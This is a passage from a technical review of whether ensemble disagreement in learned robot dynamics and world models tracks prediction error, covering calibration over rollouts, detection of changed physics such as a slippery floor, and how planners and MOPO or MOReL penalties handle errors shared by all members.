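In the next table, every member receives the average prediction as input. Each row pools all the predictions up to the row's step. "Ratio" is the mean absolute error divided by the mean spread, and "coverage" is the share of outcomes within one spread of the prediction.

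| Steps | Released model: ratio, coverage | Rebuilt model: ratio, coverage | Five complete models: ratio, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3, 16% | 2.1, 36% | 1.4, 50% |
| 8 | 15.1, 10% | 6.3, 14% | 3.4, 23% |
| 32 | 22.6, 7% | 8.0, 11% | 4.4, 18% |
| 100 | 33.4, 4.6% | 10.5, 8% | 5.2, 15% |
| 368 | 34.4, 3.6% | 13.0, 6% | 5.1, 15% |

The first column of results covers 20 trajectories, and the other two cover four. On those four, the released model's ratio over 100 steps was 25.7, still worse than the rebuilt model's. Between the first step and the full 368, the released model's error on these trajectories grew 13-fold, while its spread grew only 1.6-fold.

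Both sets of figures may understate how far the spread falls short of the error. Singh retrained the rebuilt model five times so that each of the ten walks was held out once, which gave 20 test trajectories. The one-step ratio rose from 2.1 to 3.8. Testing a model on its own training walks had no clear effect at one step but lowered the ratio over 100 steps by about a third. If the released model was trained on the walks in this test, its coverage on new walks could be below 4.6%.

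Singh then let each member follow its own predictions. Coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33% for the released model. On the four held-out trajectories, it reached 46% for the rebuilt model and 60% for the five complete models. When each walk was held out once, coverage was 42% for shared-trunk ensembles and 48% for ensembles of three complete models.

Separate rollouts closed about three-quarters of the gap between the released model's error and its spread, measured on a logarithmic scale. That is enough to reduce an error-to-spread ratio of 33 to about 2.4. A score that penalises intervals for both unnecessary width and missed outcomes also improved, so the gain did not come merely from widening every interval.

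The released model's 33% is also higher than its 16% at one step, probably because members that follow separate trajectories send different inputs through the trunk and so get different features from it. Separate rollouts may therefore recover some of the variety that sharing the trunk suppresses, but they also require most of the computation that sharing would save.

Whether a growing gap between spread and error is a fault depends on how the spread is used. Singh points out that MOPO uses its penalty to bound the model's one-step error at the states a policy visits, so the penalty does not need to follow accumulated error. For that purpose, the shortfall at the first step matters most. A safety margin around the robot's predicted position two seconds ahead does depend on accumulated error, so the relevant row is the one for 100 steps.

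Li and colleagues state in a later version of their paper that uncertainty is "effectively propagated over long horizons". Singh's results contradict this for rollouts that feed back the ensemble's average prediction. However, when the released code trains a policy, each simulated robot follows a single ensemble member, which Singh did not test.

### Whether the ranking is more than a count of steps

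Li and colleagues wrote that the spread "closely follows the trend of the prediction error", which they thought justified using it as a measure of trust, but they gave no correlation coefficient. Singh found a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps between the penalty and the total error across all 45 variables. At the first step, where the comparison is between trajectories, the correlation was 0.83.

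A high correlation between spread and error over a rollout can be misleading, because both tend to rise with the number of steps. When Singh paired each trajectory's spread with the error of a different trajectory, the two still rose together over 128 steps for about 42 of the 45 variables on average. The step number alone would therefore rank errors fairly well, without extra computation.

The ensemble did better than such a counter at every length of 8 steps or more. After Singh removed the effects of trajectory and step number, the spread still had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, so it helped identify which predictions were worse. The spread also did better than another signal that needs no extra computation, the size of the predicted change in state, in a test on 70 shorter stretches of walking. Over full 368-step rollouts, its advantage over that signal was clear by rank correlation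 but not by linear correlation.

### A variance that training drives to zero

The total variance of a probabilistic ensemble includes the variance each member predicts as well as the spread between members. In the released model, the predicted variances add almost nothing, so they don't make up for the spread being too small. At the first step, the standard deviation that members predicted was 1,827 times smaller than the error.

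Li and colleagues interpreted the low values as a sign that the environment has little randomness. Singh traced them to the loss function in the code. During training, each member draws a random sample $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$ from its predicted bell curve, where $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is the squared distance between this sample and the true outcome $y$. Averaged over the draws, the loss is

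$$E\big[(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-y)^2\big]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2 .$$

This quantity is smallest when $\sigma$ is zero, however noisy the data are. Dividing the squared error by the variance, as in the usual loss for a probabilistic ensemble, prevents this.

Singh trained the same kind of output head on artificial data whose noise varied by a factor of 25, to rule out the possibility that the robot's data just contain little noise. With the released loss, the predicted standard deviation was about 22 times too small and nearly constant. With the usual loss, its typical level was almost exactly right, but it captured only part of the variation in noise.

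The penalty uses only the spread between members, so the fault does not affect it directly. The fault would affect anyone who added the two variances to form an interval, or who sampled from the members' bell curves to widen a rollout, since the samples would barely differ from the means. Correcting the loss doesn't enlarge the spread. Five complete models trained with the usual loss covered 15.5% of outcomes over 100 steps, compared with 15.3% for five trained with the released loss.

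The fault may be uncommon. Singh examined ten public programs with the same kind of variance head, which derives from PETS, and only one had an option to train it on sampled squared error.

### What rescaling repaired

If the spread ranks errors well, an engineer can try multiplying it by a factor chosen from data. For the released model, no single factor works for all prediction lengths, because the factor required is 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368 steps. A factor chosen at one step would leave the intervals over 100 steps almost five times too narrow.

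Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each prediction length on nine of the walks and tested it on the tenth, repeating this with each walk as the test. At all six lengths, the share of outcomes within one rescaled spread was within ten percentage points of the 68% expected from a bell curve. A bell curve would also put 95% of outcomes within two rescaled spreads, but over 100 steps only 84% fell in that range. A multiplier changes the width of the assumed bell curve but not its shape, and the model made very large errors more often than that shape implies.

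These multipliers describe the errors of a model that may have trained on the same walks. Singh repeated the exercise with rebuilt models and walks held out of their training, and the results were mixed. Pooled over all those walks, coverage at 100 steps was 67%. But when each multiplier was scored separately on each held-out test at each length, only 72 of 180 results were close enough to the target. The multipliers were about right on average, though the intervals for individual stretches of walking were often much too wide or too narrow. Multipliers fitted to one model also failed to transfer to another, so an engineer would have to refit them for each new model.

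All of these results come from recordings of one robot using one gait, which amount to 0.13% of the data that the original method uses for training. Singh trained no policies, so the study doesn't measure how much a spread of the wrong size harms a policy that learns from it.

### Adding members under different schemes

Singh did not vary the number of members systematically. Shahid and Fleming (2025) did so in *HopCast*, while comparing rollout schemes on five simulated systems with known equations. The systems include a predator-prey model, a model nerve cell and the Lorenz system, which is a simplified, chaotic model of convection. Each ensemble consisted of complete networks that predicted their own variances, and the rollouts lasted 300 or 400 steps.

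In the scheme that Shahid and Fleming call Expectation, each member follows its own mean prediction. In trajectory sampling, each particle stays with one member and draws each next state from that member's predicted bell curve. Trajectory sampling and moment matching both use 20 particles per member.

They measured coverage for nine intervals, with targets ranging from 10% to 90% of outcomes, and added up the squared differences from those targets. A total of 0.09 corresponds to missing each target by about 10 percentage points. The table averages their results over the five systems at each of three levels of measurement noise.

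| Scheme | Members | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member follows its own mean | 4 to 8 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Trajectory sampling | 3 or 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Moment matching | 4 to 8 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

With little noise, following the means gave the best calibration, and on the Lorenz system its intervals were nearly perfect. With more noise, trajectory sampling did much better. Shahid and Fleming added the noise to the recorded states after simulating them, so it did not accumulate in the true trajectories. Sampling noise at every step still improved coverage, possibly because the noisy training data made the networks less accurate and the wider intervals compensated for their errors.

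For one variable of the Lorenz system, Shahid and Fleming increased the number of ensemble members from 2 to 15. When each member followed its own mean, the intervals began too narrow and ended too wide, with little change after 13 members. Under trajectory sampling, the intervals changed only slightly, and not at all after four members. Under moment matching, they widened at first and then levelled off while still too narrow, so adding more members could not have corrected them.

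Part of this pattern follows from how the intervals were calculated. The variance formula divides by the number of trajectories, so if each member supplies only one trajectory, two members give on average half the true variance and 15 give 93% of it. Trajectory sampling uses 20 particles per member, which is enough to estimate the noise well even with two members, so only the variance from differences between members is still too small.

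For each scheme and system, Shahid and Fleming added members until the calibration was good. The averages in the table therefore show each scheme at a favourable size, and a controller limited to three or five members could do worse. The best size also depended on the scheme, so a number that is enough under trajectory sampling may be too small if each member follows its own mean.

Separate rollouts eventually made the Lorenz intervals too wide, but the ANYmal intervals stayed too narrow. Chaos is one likely reason, because it magnifies small differences between members until their trajectories scatter across the system's whole range. Shahid and Fleming's networks also shared no layers, and the intervals included the members' own variances, which training had not driven to zero. All the test trajectories began in the same range of states as the training data, so good calibration here is not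 evidence of good calibration in unfamiliar states.

Moment matching can also make control much worse. On the half-cheetah, Shahid and Fleming list rewards from the original PETS experiments of about 7,100 for trajectory sampling, 5,700 for following the means and 200 for moment matching. The schemes scored almost equally on the other three tasks, so testing on a simple task may not reveal that a scheme is poor.

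HopCast makes a single prediction instead of using the spread, and uses a second network to look up the errors the model made from similar states, starting points and time steps. Its average calibration error was 0.046, compared with 0.075 for trajectory sampling. The second network can only correct rollouts up to the length it trained on, and it needs records of past errors from situations similar to the present one.

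### Rollouts that return to familiar states

Even when the spread describes only the latest step, it can grow along with the error if the rollout moves into unfamiliar states. In the recurrent state-space models that *Biased Dreams* examines, rollouts moved toward familiar states instead. These image-based models are the world models of the Dreamer family of learning methods.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks with five training runs each. As in UNISafe, a separate ensemble of five networks measured the disagreement about each next latent state. For each run and task, the researchers chose ten starting states with the least disagreement and ten with the most, and predicted 50 steps from each. To find the error, they decoded the predicted latent states into body positions and compared them with a simulation of the same actions.

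The error in body position grew in rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement stayed low and steady in the familiar case, while in the unfamiliar case it began high but soon fell to the same low level. A controller that stopped a rollout when disagreement passed a threshold might stop at the beginning, but it would become less likely to stop later.

A two-dimensional plot of the latent states suggests a cause. Rollouts that started in unfamiliar regions turned towards the paths the model had learned from its training data. Suppose each predicted step halves the distance between the latent state and the familiar region, and disagreement is proportional to this distance. After five steps the disagreement would have fallen by 97%, but the real robot may still be in its unusual position or have fallen over.

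At each step of such a rollout, the ensemble's agreement may be justified, because the latent state it receives is familiar. The error lies in how the rollout reached that state. The researchers therefore suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot solve the problem and that the latent model itself has to change. Letting members follow separate rollouts would help little if they all returned to the same familiar region.

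On the half-cheetah, by contrast, an ensemble that predicted joint positions and velocities produced an unstable rollout from an unfamiliar state, with high error and high disagreement. Such a rollout is useless for prediction, but a controller can reject it because the disagreement is clearly high.

*Biased Dreams* presents the drift towards familiar states as a qualitative observation, based on the best training run for each task. The comparison with the state-based ensemble covers only one simulated robot. Some of the measured error may come from the imperfect decoder that translates latent states into positions. Some starting states were chosen for their unusually high disagreement, so disagreement would probably fall somewhat in any model, but this doesn't apply to the familiar starting states, where error grew and disagreement stayed flat.

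### Ranking errors when the actions are unfamiliar

In the ANYmal and Dreamer results, trained policies chose the actions. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, disagreement among five image-feature predictors no longer tracked their errors when the actions were random. The predictors used the same frozen image network but had different starting weights, and they forecast a simulated cheetah five steps ahead. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 with actions from a task policy (95% interval 0.64 to 0.72) and 0.03 with random actions (−0.03 to 0.08).

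A second test varied the starting situation and the actions separately, moving each away from the policy's behaviour in four stages. The ranking got worse as either one moved further away. Ordinary starting states therefore do not make disagreement reliable when the planned actions are unusual. This matters for planners because many start by proposing random action sequences.

As in *Biased Dreams*, the predictions for different actions also lay closer together than the real outcomes did, and they moved towards the training data. But the experiment did not establish the full pattern of attraction, and it can't show that this movement caused the poor ranking.

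Other types of model showed higher correlations. In a test that mixed familiar and unfamiliar situations, the correlation was 0.78 for three TD-MPC2 models and 0.42 for three LeWorldModel models. The near-zero correlation under random actions therefore describes one family of predictors, and an engineer would need to measure the ranking for each model.

An equal mixture of disagreement and a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking slightly for the first five predictors, but it lowered the correlation by 0.02 for TD-MPC2 and 0.03 for LeWorldModel. All these tests used the same simulated cheetah.

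### Which jobs the spread could do

The uses of spread in control need different properties, and the experiments support some of them only under particular conditions.

| Setting | Ranking errors | Matching their size |
|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, average prediction fed back | Good, correlation 0.90 | Poor, coverage 4.6% over 100 steps |
| ANYmal, separate rollouts | Not reported | Better but still too small, coverage 33% |
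| Complete networks on known equations, trajectory sampling | Not reported | Fairly good, targets missed by about 9 points |
| Complete networks on known equations, each following its own mean | Not reported | Good with little noise, worse with more |
| Recurrent latent model | Detects an unfamiliar start, then loses track of the error | Poor over a rollout |
| Image-feature predictors, policy actions | Moderate, correlation 0.68 | Not measured |
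| Image-feature predictors, random actions | No clear relation, correlation 0.03 | Not measured |

For ANYmal walks like the recorded ones, one could use the spread to decide which predicted steps to penalize more, or where to cut off a rollout once someone had set the threshold from measured errors. In the recurrent latent models, the spread could help reject an unfamiliar starting state, but a low value later in the rollout did not show that the prediction was accurate. For the image-feature predictors, one could not reliably use it to choose between random action sequences. On the systems with known equations, ensembles of complete networks produced widths that were, on average, fairly close to the real errors without rescaling. This was true at every noise level under trajectory sampling, and at low noise when each member followed its own mean. Those tests used familiar starting states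 and an ensemble size chosen for good calibration.

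## When the physics changes but the inputs look familiar

In the robot tests so far, the physics stayed the same as in the training data. When a robot is in use, the floor can become slippery, its load can get heavier or its gripper can wear down. The model then receives inputs much like those it trained on, but they lead to different outcomes.

*Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) gives the standard terms for the two cases. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the distribution of outcomes for a given input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. In a concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes and $p(x)$ stays the same. For a dynamics model, $x$ is the recent states and the action, and $y$ is the next state. ANYmal's first sideways trot is a covariate shift because the inputs are new. Its first step onto ice is a concept shift because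 the same recent states and action now lead to a different next state.

In control, a pure rule change seldom lasts longer than one step. Once a foot slips, the slip becomes part of the next input.

### What the spread can respond to

After training, each member is a fixed function $f_m$ of its input, so the spread at $x$ depends only on $f_1(x),\dots,f_M(x)$. If the ice doesn't change $x$, the spread is the same as on a dry floor. In the invented example of ANYmal's ordinary walk, the five predictions averaged 0.51 metres per second with a spread of 0.014. If the robot slips and reaches only 0.30, the error is 0.21 but the spread is still 0.014. An exact Bayesian model would have the same limitation until someone updated it with new outcomes. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that a new input doesn't alter the posterior, the distribution over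 weights that the model learned from its data.

One step later, the input includes a velocity of 0.30 after commands that normally produce 0.51. The robot sometimes walks slowly, so the velocity may be familiar and only the mismatch between command and response new. The spread rises only if the change shows up in the input, the members use that information, and their predictions respond to it differently.

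Some physical properties can be inferred only from certain kinds of motion. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a finger pushing objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Drag can be inferred when an object glides freely, because its speed then decays as $e^{-\gamma t}$, where $\gamma$ is the drag coefficient. Mass affects how much a push changes the object's speed, and stiffness mainly affects the brief peak of the contact force. A network trained to estimate drag recovered it almost exactly from images of free glides. It did worse on stretches dominated by contact, even when given the object's true position and velocity.

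Jin and Chou (2026), in *IMPULSE*, used T-shaped blocks that looked identical but differed in friction, bounciness and resistance to turning, none of which a single image can reveal. Giving a predictor the results of three test pushes reduced its error in predicting motion one second ahead by about 12% on 512 new blocks. There was no improvement at the moment of contact, but the benefit grew afterwards as the blocks' motions diverged.

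### Three predictors and a sliding block

Khan and Šiljak tested whether spread responds to changed physics in Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a table. They used DINO-WM, a world model with a frozen image encoder, DINOv2, that turns each camera image into 256 lists of 384 numbers. A separate network predicts those numbers for the next image from three images, the actions, and the pusher's position and velocity. Its only information about the block comes from the images.

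Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors with different starting weights, each on a resampled set of 4,000 episodes. To measure errors in physical units, they trained a small network to read the block's position from the encoded image. They applied this network to each prediction and compared the position it gave with the true position in the simulator. Errors are in pixels of a 512-pixel frame, in which the block is 120 pixels across.

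Each condition had 200 pairs of rollouts. Both rollouts in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but something changed partway through one of them. The predictors forecast one step ahead from the last three real images, so their input could include evidence of the change. That isn't possible in a planner's imagined rollout, which uses no real images after the first.

The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged rollout. The observed residual is the difference between the predicted encoding and the encoding of the actual image.

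| Change | Error in block position | Spread | Observed residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Block shoved 80 pixels, at that step | 11.2 | 1.00 | 5.08 |
| Lighting | No physical effect | 1.13 | Not reported |

On the slippery floor, the block kept sliding after the pusher stopped touching it. The error almost tripled, but the ensemble's spread fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of rollouts on the normal floor went off in only 2% of those on the slippery floor.

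The shove wasn't yet in the ensemble's input, so the predictions had to be the same with or without it, and the value of 1.00 isn't evidence against the ensemble. Two steps later, the input images showed the displaced block, and the spread was 0.74 times its normal value. The alarm went off in 3% of rollouts. A fifth change, a sluggish pusher, had no effect on any of the three quantities, so it doesn't test the spread.

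The lighting result is weaker than the slippery-floor result. The harmless lighting change produced a 13% rise, compared with 7% for changed friction, but Khan and Šiljak couldn't distinguish the two in a check on 30 rollouts. In the same check, the fall on the slippery floor appeared for every pair of ensemble members.

Measurement error doesn't explain the slippery-floor result either. The network that estimates the block's position was off by about 5 pixels, compared with a typical prediction error of 8 pixels. When Khan and Šiljak removed its bias by applying it to the real image as well as to the prediction, the increase in error went from 2.79-fold to 3.04-fold.

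### What the spread followed instead

When the physics did not change, the spread correlated moderately with the error in block position one step ahead (rank correlation 0.56). In imagined rollouts, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15, although the spread kept growing. When Khan and Šiljak pooled all the steps, the step number alone ranked errors as well as the spread did, but in Singh's ANYmal tests the spread did better than a step counter.

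The spread also tended to be larger when the block moved farther, with a rank correlation of 0.57. This could have distorted the comparisons, because each physical change also altered how far the block moved. Higher friction between pusher and block, for example, reduced the spread mainly because the block moved less. But on the slippery floor the block moved almost twice as far per step, which should have raised the spread. When Khan and Šiljak divided the steps into five groups by distance moved, the spread was lower on the slippery floor in every group.

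They don't fully explain why it fell. One possibility is that the block often slid when the pusher wasn't touching it. In the training data, a block stays still when the pusher isn't touching it, so all three members may have confidently predicted that it would stop.

Unfamiliar actions change the input, so the spread should have responded to them. By step 10 of imagined rollouts, they had raised the error from 38 to 99 pixels, a factor of 2.6, but the spread by a factor of only 1.2. By step 50, the spread was lower than with familiar actions. The members received every action, so missing information can't explain the weak response. They probably agreed for the same reasons they agree on other unfamiliar inputs, such as shared design and training data.

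### Taking the motion out of the images

Khan and Šiljak tested whether the frozen encoder had discarded the evidence of the slippery floor, which could explain why the members missed it. They trained a classifier to tell encoded images of the slippery floor from those of the normal floor, using the same three-image windows as the predictors. Given one window of each kind, it would rank the slippery one higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For changed friction the figure was only 60%, so the encoder probably lost much of the evidence in that case. Khan and Šiljak acknowledge that the classifier may have relied on where the block ended up rather than on how it moved.

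They then took 40 rollouts and replaced the two earlier images in the predictors' input with copies of the current one. This removed all evidence of motion but left the scene and the actions unchanged. On the slippery floor, the block typically moved 46 pixels across the three original images, so a predictor that used this motion should have done much worse after the replacement.

The predictions barely changed, with the predicted block position typically moving by less than a pixel. The members' errors in the encoded image rose by 2 to 3%, and the spread rose by 5%. The original DINO-WM predictor, which had far more training, had an error in block position that fell from 16.4 to 16.1 pixels without the motion.

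For comparison, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier images with ones from a different rollout. Errors in the encoded image rose by 6 to 65%, depending on the predictor and the floor, and the spread rose by about a quarter. The predictors therefore used what the earlier images showed but made almost no use of how the block had moved between them.

Training did little to make them use it. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the latest image and the action almost determine the next image. Friction was also the same throughout the training data, so one fixed law of motion was enough.

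In their pushing task, Tan and colleagues also found that what can be read from a model's internal state depends on what the model was trained to predict. Velocity barely changes the next image but strongly affects the image sixteen steps later. A linear readout of the internal state explained 30% of the variation in velocity when the model was trained to predict only the next step, and 64% when it was also trained to predict 4 and 16 steps ahead. A model that received touch readings as input but wasn't trained to predict them gave no usable readout of stiffness.

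A model can use a property even when the readout of that property is poor. One of Tan and colleagues' models gave a poor readout of drag, yet its forecasts of gliding objects changed with drag at almost exactly the right rate. Khan and Šiljak's test avoids this problem because it changes the input and measures the effect on the predictions.

### Whether more varied members would help

Khan and Šiljak infer that a more diverse ensemble would not repair the spread. Let $c$ be the current image and action, and $v$ the block's motion in the earlier images. If every member satisfies

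$$f_m(c,v)=f_m(c),$$

then the spread also depends only on $c$, however many members there are and however much they differ. Evidence that appears only in $v$ can't affect it.

This follows if the equation holds for every member, but Khan and Šiljak tested it on only four predictors, the original and the three members. All four had the same design, frozen encoder and training task. More members of that kind would probably not use motion either. The result is weaker evidence about an ensemble that includes other encoders, or members trained to predict further ahead, because some of those members might use motion.

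Members of the same design could still disagree about unfamiliar motion if they kept some of their initial randomness. In Young's linear example, larger random starting weights produced more spread in directions that the training data never covered. The Push-T training data never included a block sliding without contact, so adding a fixed random function to each member (randomised priors) might make the members disagree about that motion. Khan and Šiljak list randomised priors and different encoders as tests still to run.

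The ensemble members were also trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original predictor, and their errors on held-out data were more than twice as large. Comparing each rollout with its unchanged counterpart cancels any constant difference in spread, but it can't show how the members would have disagreed if they had been well trained. This is less of a concern for the motion test because the original predictor gave the same result.

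The evidence is narrowest in its use of a single friction value for training. Khan and Šiljak expect that training on varied friction would very likely fix this failure. They argue that the general problem would remain, because nothing in training pushes a predictor to learn about whatever else stays fixed in the data.

### The same gap in other models

The failure can also occur when the encoder isn't frozen. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model, including its image encoder, on a simulated car and then added a zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In the run they describe, the disagreement score from UNISafe stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. When mapped over the car's positions and headings, the score did not differ noticeably between the inside and outside of the zone.

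The same score did respond in some other tests. When a real robot arm suddenly jerked a tomato out of a dustpan, the score flagged the movement as an unfamiliar action. In a simulated task with a robot arm, it exceeded its threshold so often that the arm stalled. But when the world model received delayed observations of the real arm, the score again stayed below its threshold in the run shown.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a broader comparison on three simulated tasks. They multiplied every change in the state by a constant, as a stand-in for altered mass or friction. They scored each detector by how often it gave a higher value after the dynamics changed than at the same time step in an unchanged run, so guessing scores 0.5. The table compares ensemble disagreement with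 the error of a one-step prediction and with the distance of the state from the training states, which ignores dynamics.

| Task | Distance from training states | Ensemble disagreement | Observed prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Swinging up a two-link arm | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Breakout, a video game | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Disagreement detected the altered dynamics about as well as the distance measure did. Disagreement worked in Breakout, where the change made the observations themselves unusual, but was close to chance in the other two tasks. Judging by the parameter counts, the ensemble had five members, so the weakness isn't limited to ensembles of three.

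A change in the physics can also change the inputs by driving the system into unfamiliar states. In the spacecraft task of the earlier *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a stuck engine control pushed the craft into unusual states, and a detector that used only the states scored 0.92. Such shifts may explain why Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that ensembles were the best of three uncertainty methods when they altered the physical parameters of simulated environments.

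*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses ensembles of value functions to recognise changed environments. It trains the members to disagree on unfamiliar samples and treats consistent agreement as a sign that the dynamics resemble those in training. The slippery floor shows the risk of relying on agreement, although Khan and Šiljak's members were not trained to disagree on unfamiliar samples.

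### What the observed residual adds

The observed residual uses the actual outcome, which the spread does not. It doubled on the slippery floor and rose fivefold when the block was shoved. An alarm based on the residual went off in 85% of the shoved rollouts, compared with 6% for an alarm based on the spread at the same step. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) calls this approach "anomaly detection by prediction failure".

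The residual can reveal a change that the model can't represent. For example, a model that can't represent friction is still wrong if it predicts that the block will stop and the block slides on. But a large residual doesn't identify the cause, which could be a slippery floor, a faulty sensor or a situation the model always predicted badly.

The controller also can't compute the residual until the robot has acted, so a planner comparing 1,000 action sequences has no residual for any of them. Afterward, it has one only for the action the robot took. If ANYmal steps onto ice, the first evidence arrives a fiftieth of a second later, when the foot may already have slipped.

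An alarm with a strict threshold can take much longer than one step to go off. In the spacecraft task of *OOD-RL-Bench*, a detector based on prediction error scored 0.93 for altered dynamics, better than any other detector. Its threshold was the largest error seen on held-out normal data, and the detector took an average of 297 of the 334 steps remaining in the episode to raise an alarm.

A late signal can still be useful if the danger lies further ahead. In Cao and Bansal's car simulation, the prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the fast zone, early enough for a safety controller to steer it away from the obstacle. The error on the last step indicates how wrong the next predictions will be only if the change persists, so this signal would not have helped with a single shove.

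## How planners and policies seek out errors the members share

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. This favors plans that the model overestimates, so the chosen plan tends to have a larger error than the average plan. Coverage measured over ordinary predictions therefore overstates how well an interval protects the robot. Penalizing the spread of the members' predictions removes plans on which their errors differ, but not plans that every member overestimates by the same amount.

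### The best of a thousand plans

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that all have the same true value. The ensemble members all make the same error about any given plan, and these errors are independent from plan to plan, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, that prediction is 3.24 too high. Because the members agree on every plan, their spread is zero, and penalizing it would not change the planner's choice.

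Knowing the typical size of the shared error would not fix this. An interval of three standard deviations on either side of the prediction would contain the true value for 99.7% of the plans, but for the chosen plan it would do so only 26% of the time, because all 1,000 errors would have to be below three standard deviations.

The overestimate grows as the planner compares more plans. It averages 1.5 for the best of 10 plans, 2.5 for the best of 100 and 4.9 for the best of a million. These figures assume the planner draws plans at random. A planner like the one in PETS shifts its proposals towards sequences that scored well, so it can move towards a favourable error. Policy training does the same over thousands of updates.

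Real plans also differ in true value, which reduces the problem. If the true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $v$, the average overestimate of the chosen plan is

$$\frac{3.24}{\sqrt{1+v^2}} .$$

With $v=1$, the chosen plan is overestimated by 2.3, but it is also 2.3 better than the average plan. With $v=3$, the overestimate falls to 1.0. Similar plans also tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 plans give fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a large error. But Singh found that the ANYmal model made very large errors more often than a bell curve implies, so the largest error in a search would exceed these figures.

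### Plans on which the members happen to agree

Now suppose each member's prediction for a plan also has its own random deviation, again with standard deviation 1, on top of the shared error. The planner scores each plan by the members' average prediction minus their spread, calculated with the divisor $M-1$. The table gives approximate averages for the best of 1,000 plans.

| Members | Overestimate of the chosen plan | Spread of the chosen plan | Average spread of all plans |
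|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Endless | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With fewer members, the ensemble's average contains more random error, which the planner can select along with the shared error. The spread is also noisier, so the penalty favours plans on which the members agree by chance. With two members, the chosen plan's error is about twelve times its spread, compared with about three times for an infinitely large ensemble. Adding members brings the overestimate down towards 3.2 but no further, because the members share the remaining error.

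In this example, every plan had the same true disagreement, so the penalty did little to distinguish between them. When some plans lead into regions where the members disagree strongly, a penalty removes many bad choices. The planner then picks the remaining plan with the highest prediction, and a favourable error shared by the members still raises a plan's score without adding to its penalty.

### MOPO's reward penalty

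*MOPO* (2020) trains a policy inside a learned model and lowers the reward where the model may be wrong. To derive the penalty, let $e(s,a)$ be the distance between the predicted and true next states after action $a$ in state $s$. If moving the next state by one unit changes its long-term value by at most $c$, the model's error can change that value by at most $c\,e(s,a)$. For a system without randomness, the policy's true return is then at least

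$$E_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\gamma c\,e(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. A policy that does well on the penalized reward in the model must do at least as well on the ordinary reward in reality.

The engineer doesn't know $e$, so MOPO substitutes an uncertainty estimate $u$ and a chosen weight $\lambda$:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a).$$

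The guarantee still holds if $\lambda u$ is at least $\gamma c\,e$ everywhere the policy visits in the model. If $u$ is ten times too small in some states and forty times too small in others, $\lambda$ must increase fortyfold, which makes the penalty four times larger than necessary in the states where $u$ was only ten times too small.

The $u$ in MOPO's practical algorithm is not disagreement. It is the largest noise that any member predicts,

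$$u(s,a)=\max_i\lVert\Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F ,$$

where $\Sigma_i$ contains the noise member $i$ predicts for each quantity and the norm combines them into one number. This measure can include errors that all members make, but only near the training data, where training determines the variance. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the largest predicted standard deviation. It acknowledges that the estimate may not match the true dynamics outside the data and that the penalty weight needs careful tuning.

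Replacing predicted noise with disagreement doesn't solve the problem of shared error. In the earlier drag example, the true drag at speed $v$ is $v^2$, but beyond a speed of 1 the members predict $2v-1$ on average, with a spread of $0.1(v-1)$. Suppose the reward is $8v$ minus the drag. The best speed is then 4, where the true reward is 16. Beyond the data, the penalized reward in the model is

$$8v-(2v-1)-0.1\lambda(v-1)=6v+1-0.1\lambda(v-1).$$

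The penalized prediction rises with speed for any $\lambda$ below 60. With $\lambda=1$ and a top speed of 10, the policy runs at 10, where the penalized prediction is about 60 and the true reward is −20. With $\lambda$ above 60, the policy stays at the edge of the data, at a speed of 1 and a reward of 7. No value of $\lambda$ leads to a speed of 4, because the predicted reward and the penalty are both linear in speed.

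### MOReL's stop

*MOReL* (2020) stops trajectories instead of gradually reducing their reward. It measures the largest difference between any two members' predictions,

$$\operatorname{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\lVert\mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)\rVert_2 ,$$

and compares it with a threshold $h$:

$$\text{next state}=\begin{cases}\text{the model's prediction} & \text{if } \operatorname{disc}(s,a)\le h,\\ \text{HALT} & \text{if } \operatorname{disc}(s,a)>h.\end{cases}$$

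HALT is an artificial state that the trajectory can't leave and that gives a reward of $-\kappa$. A large enough $\kappa$ makes any plan likely to reach HALT unattractive.

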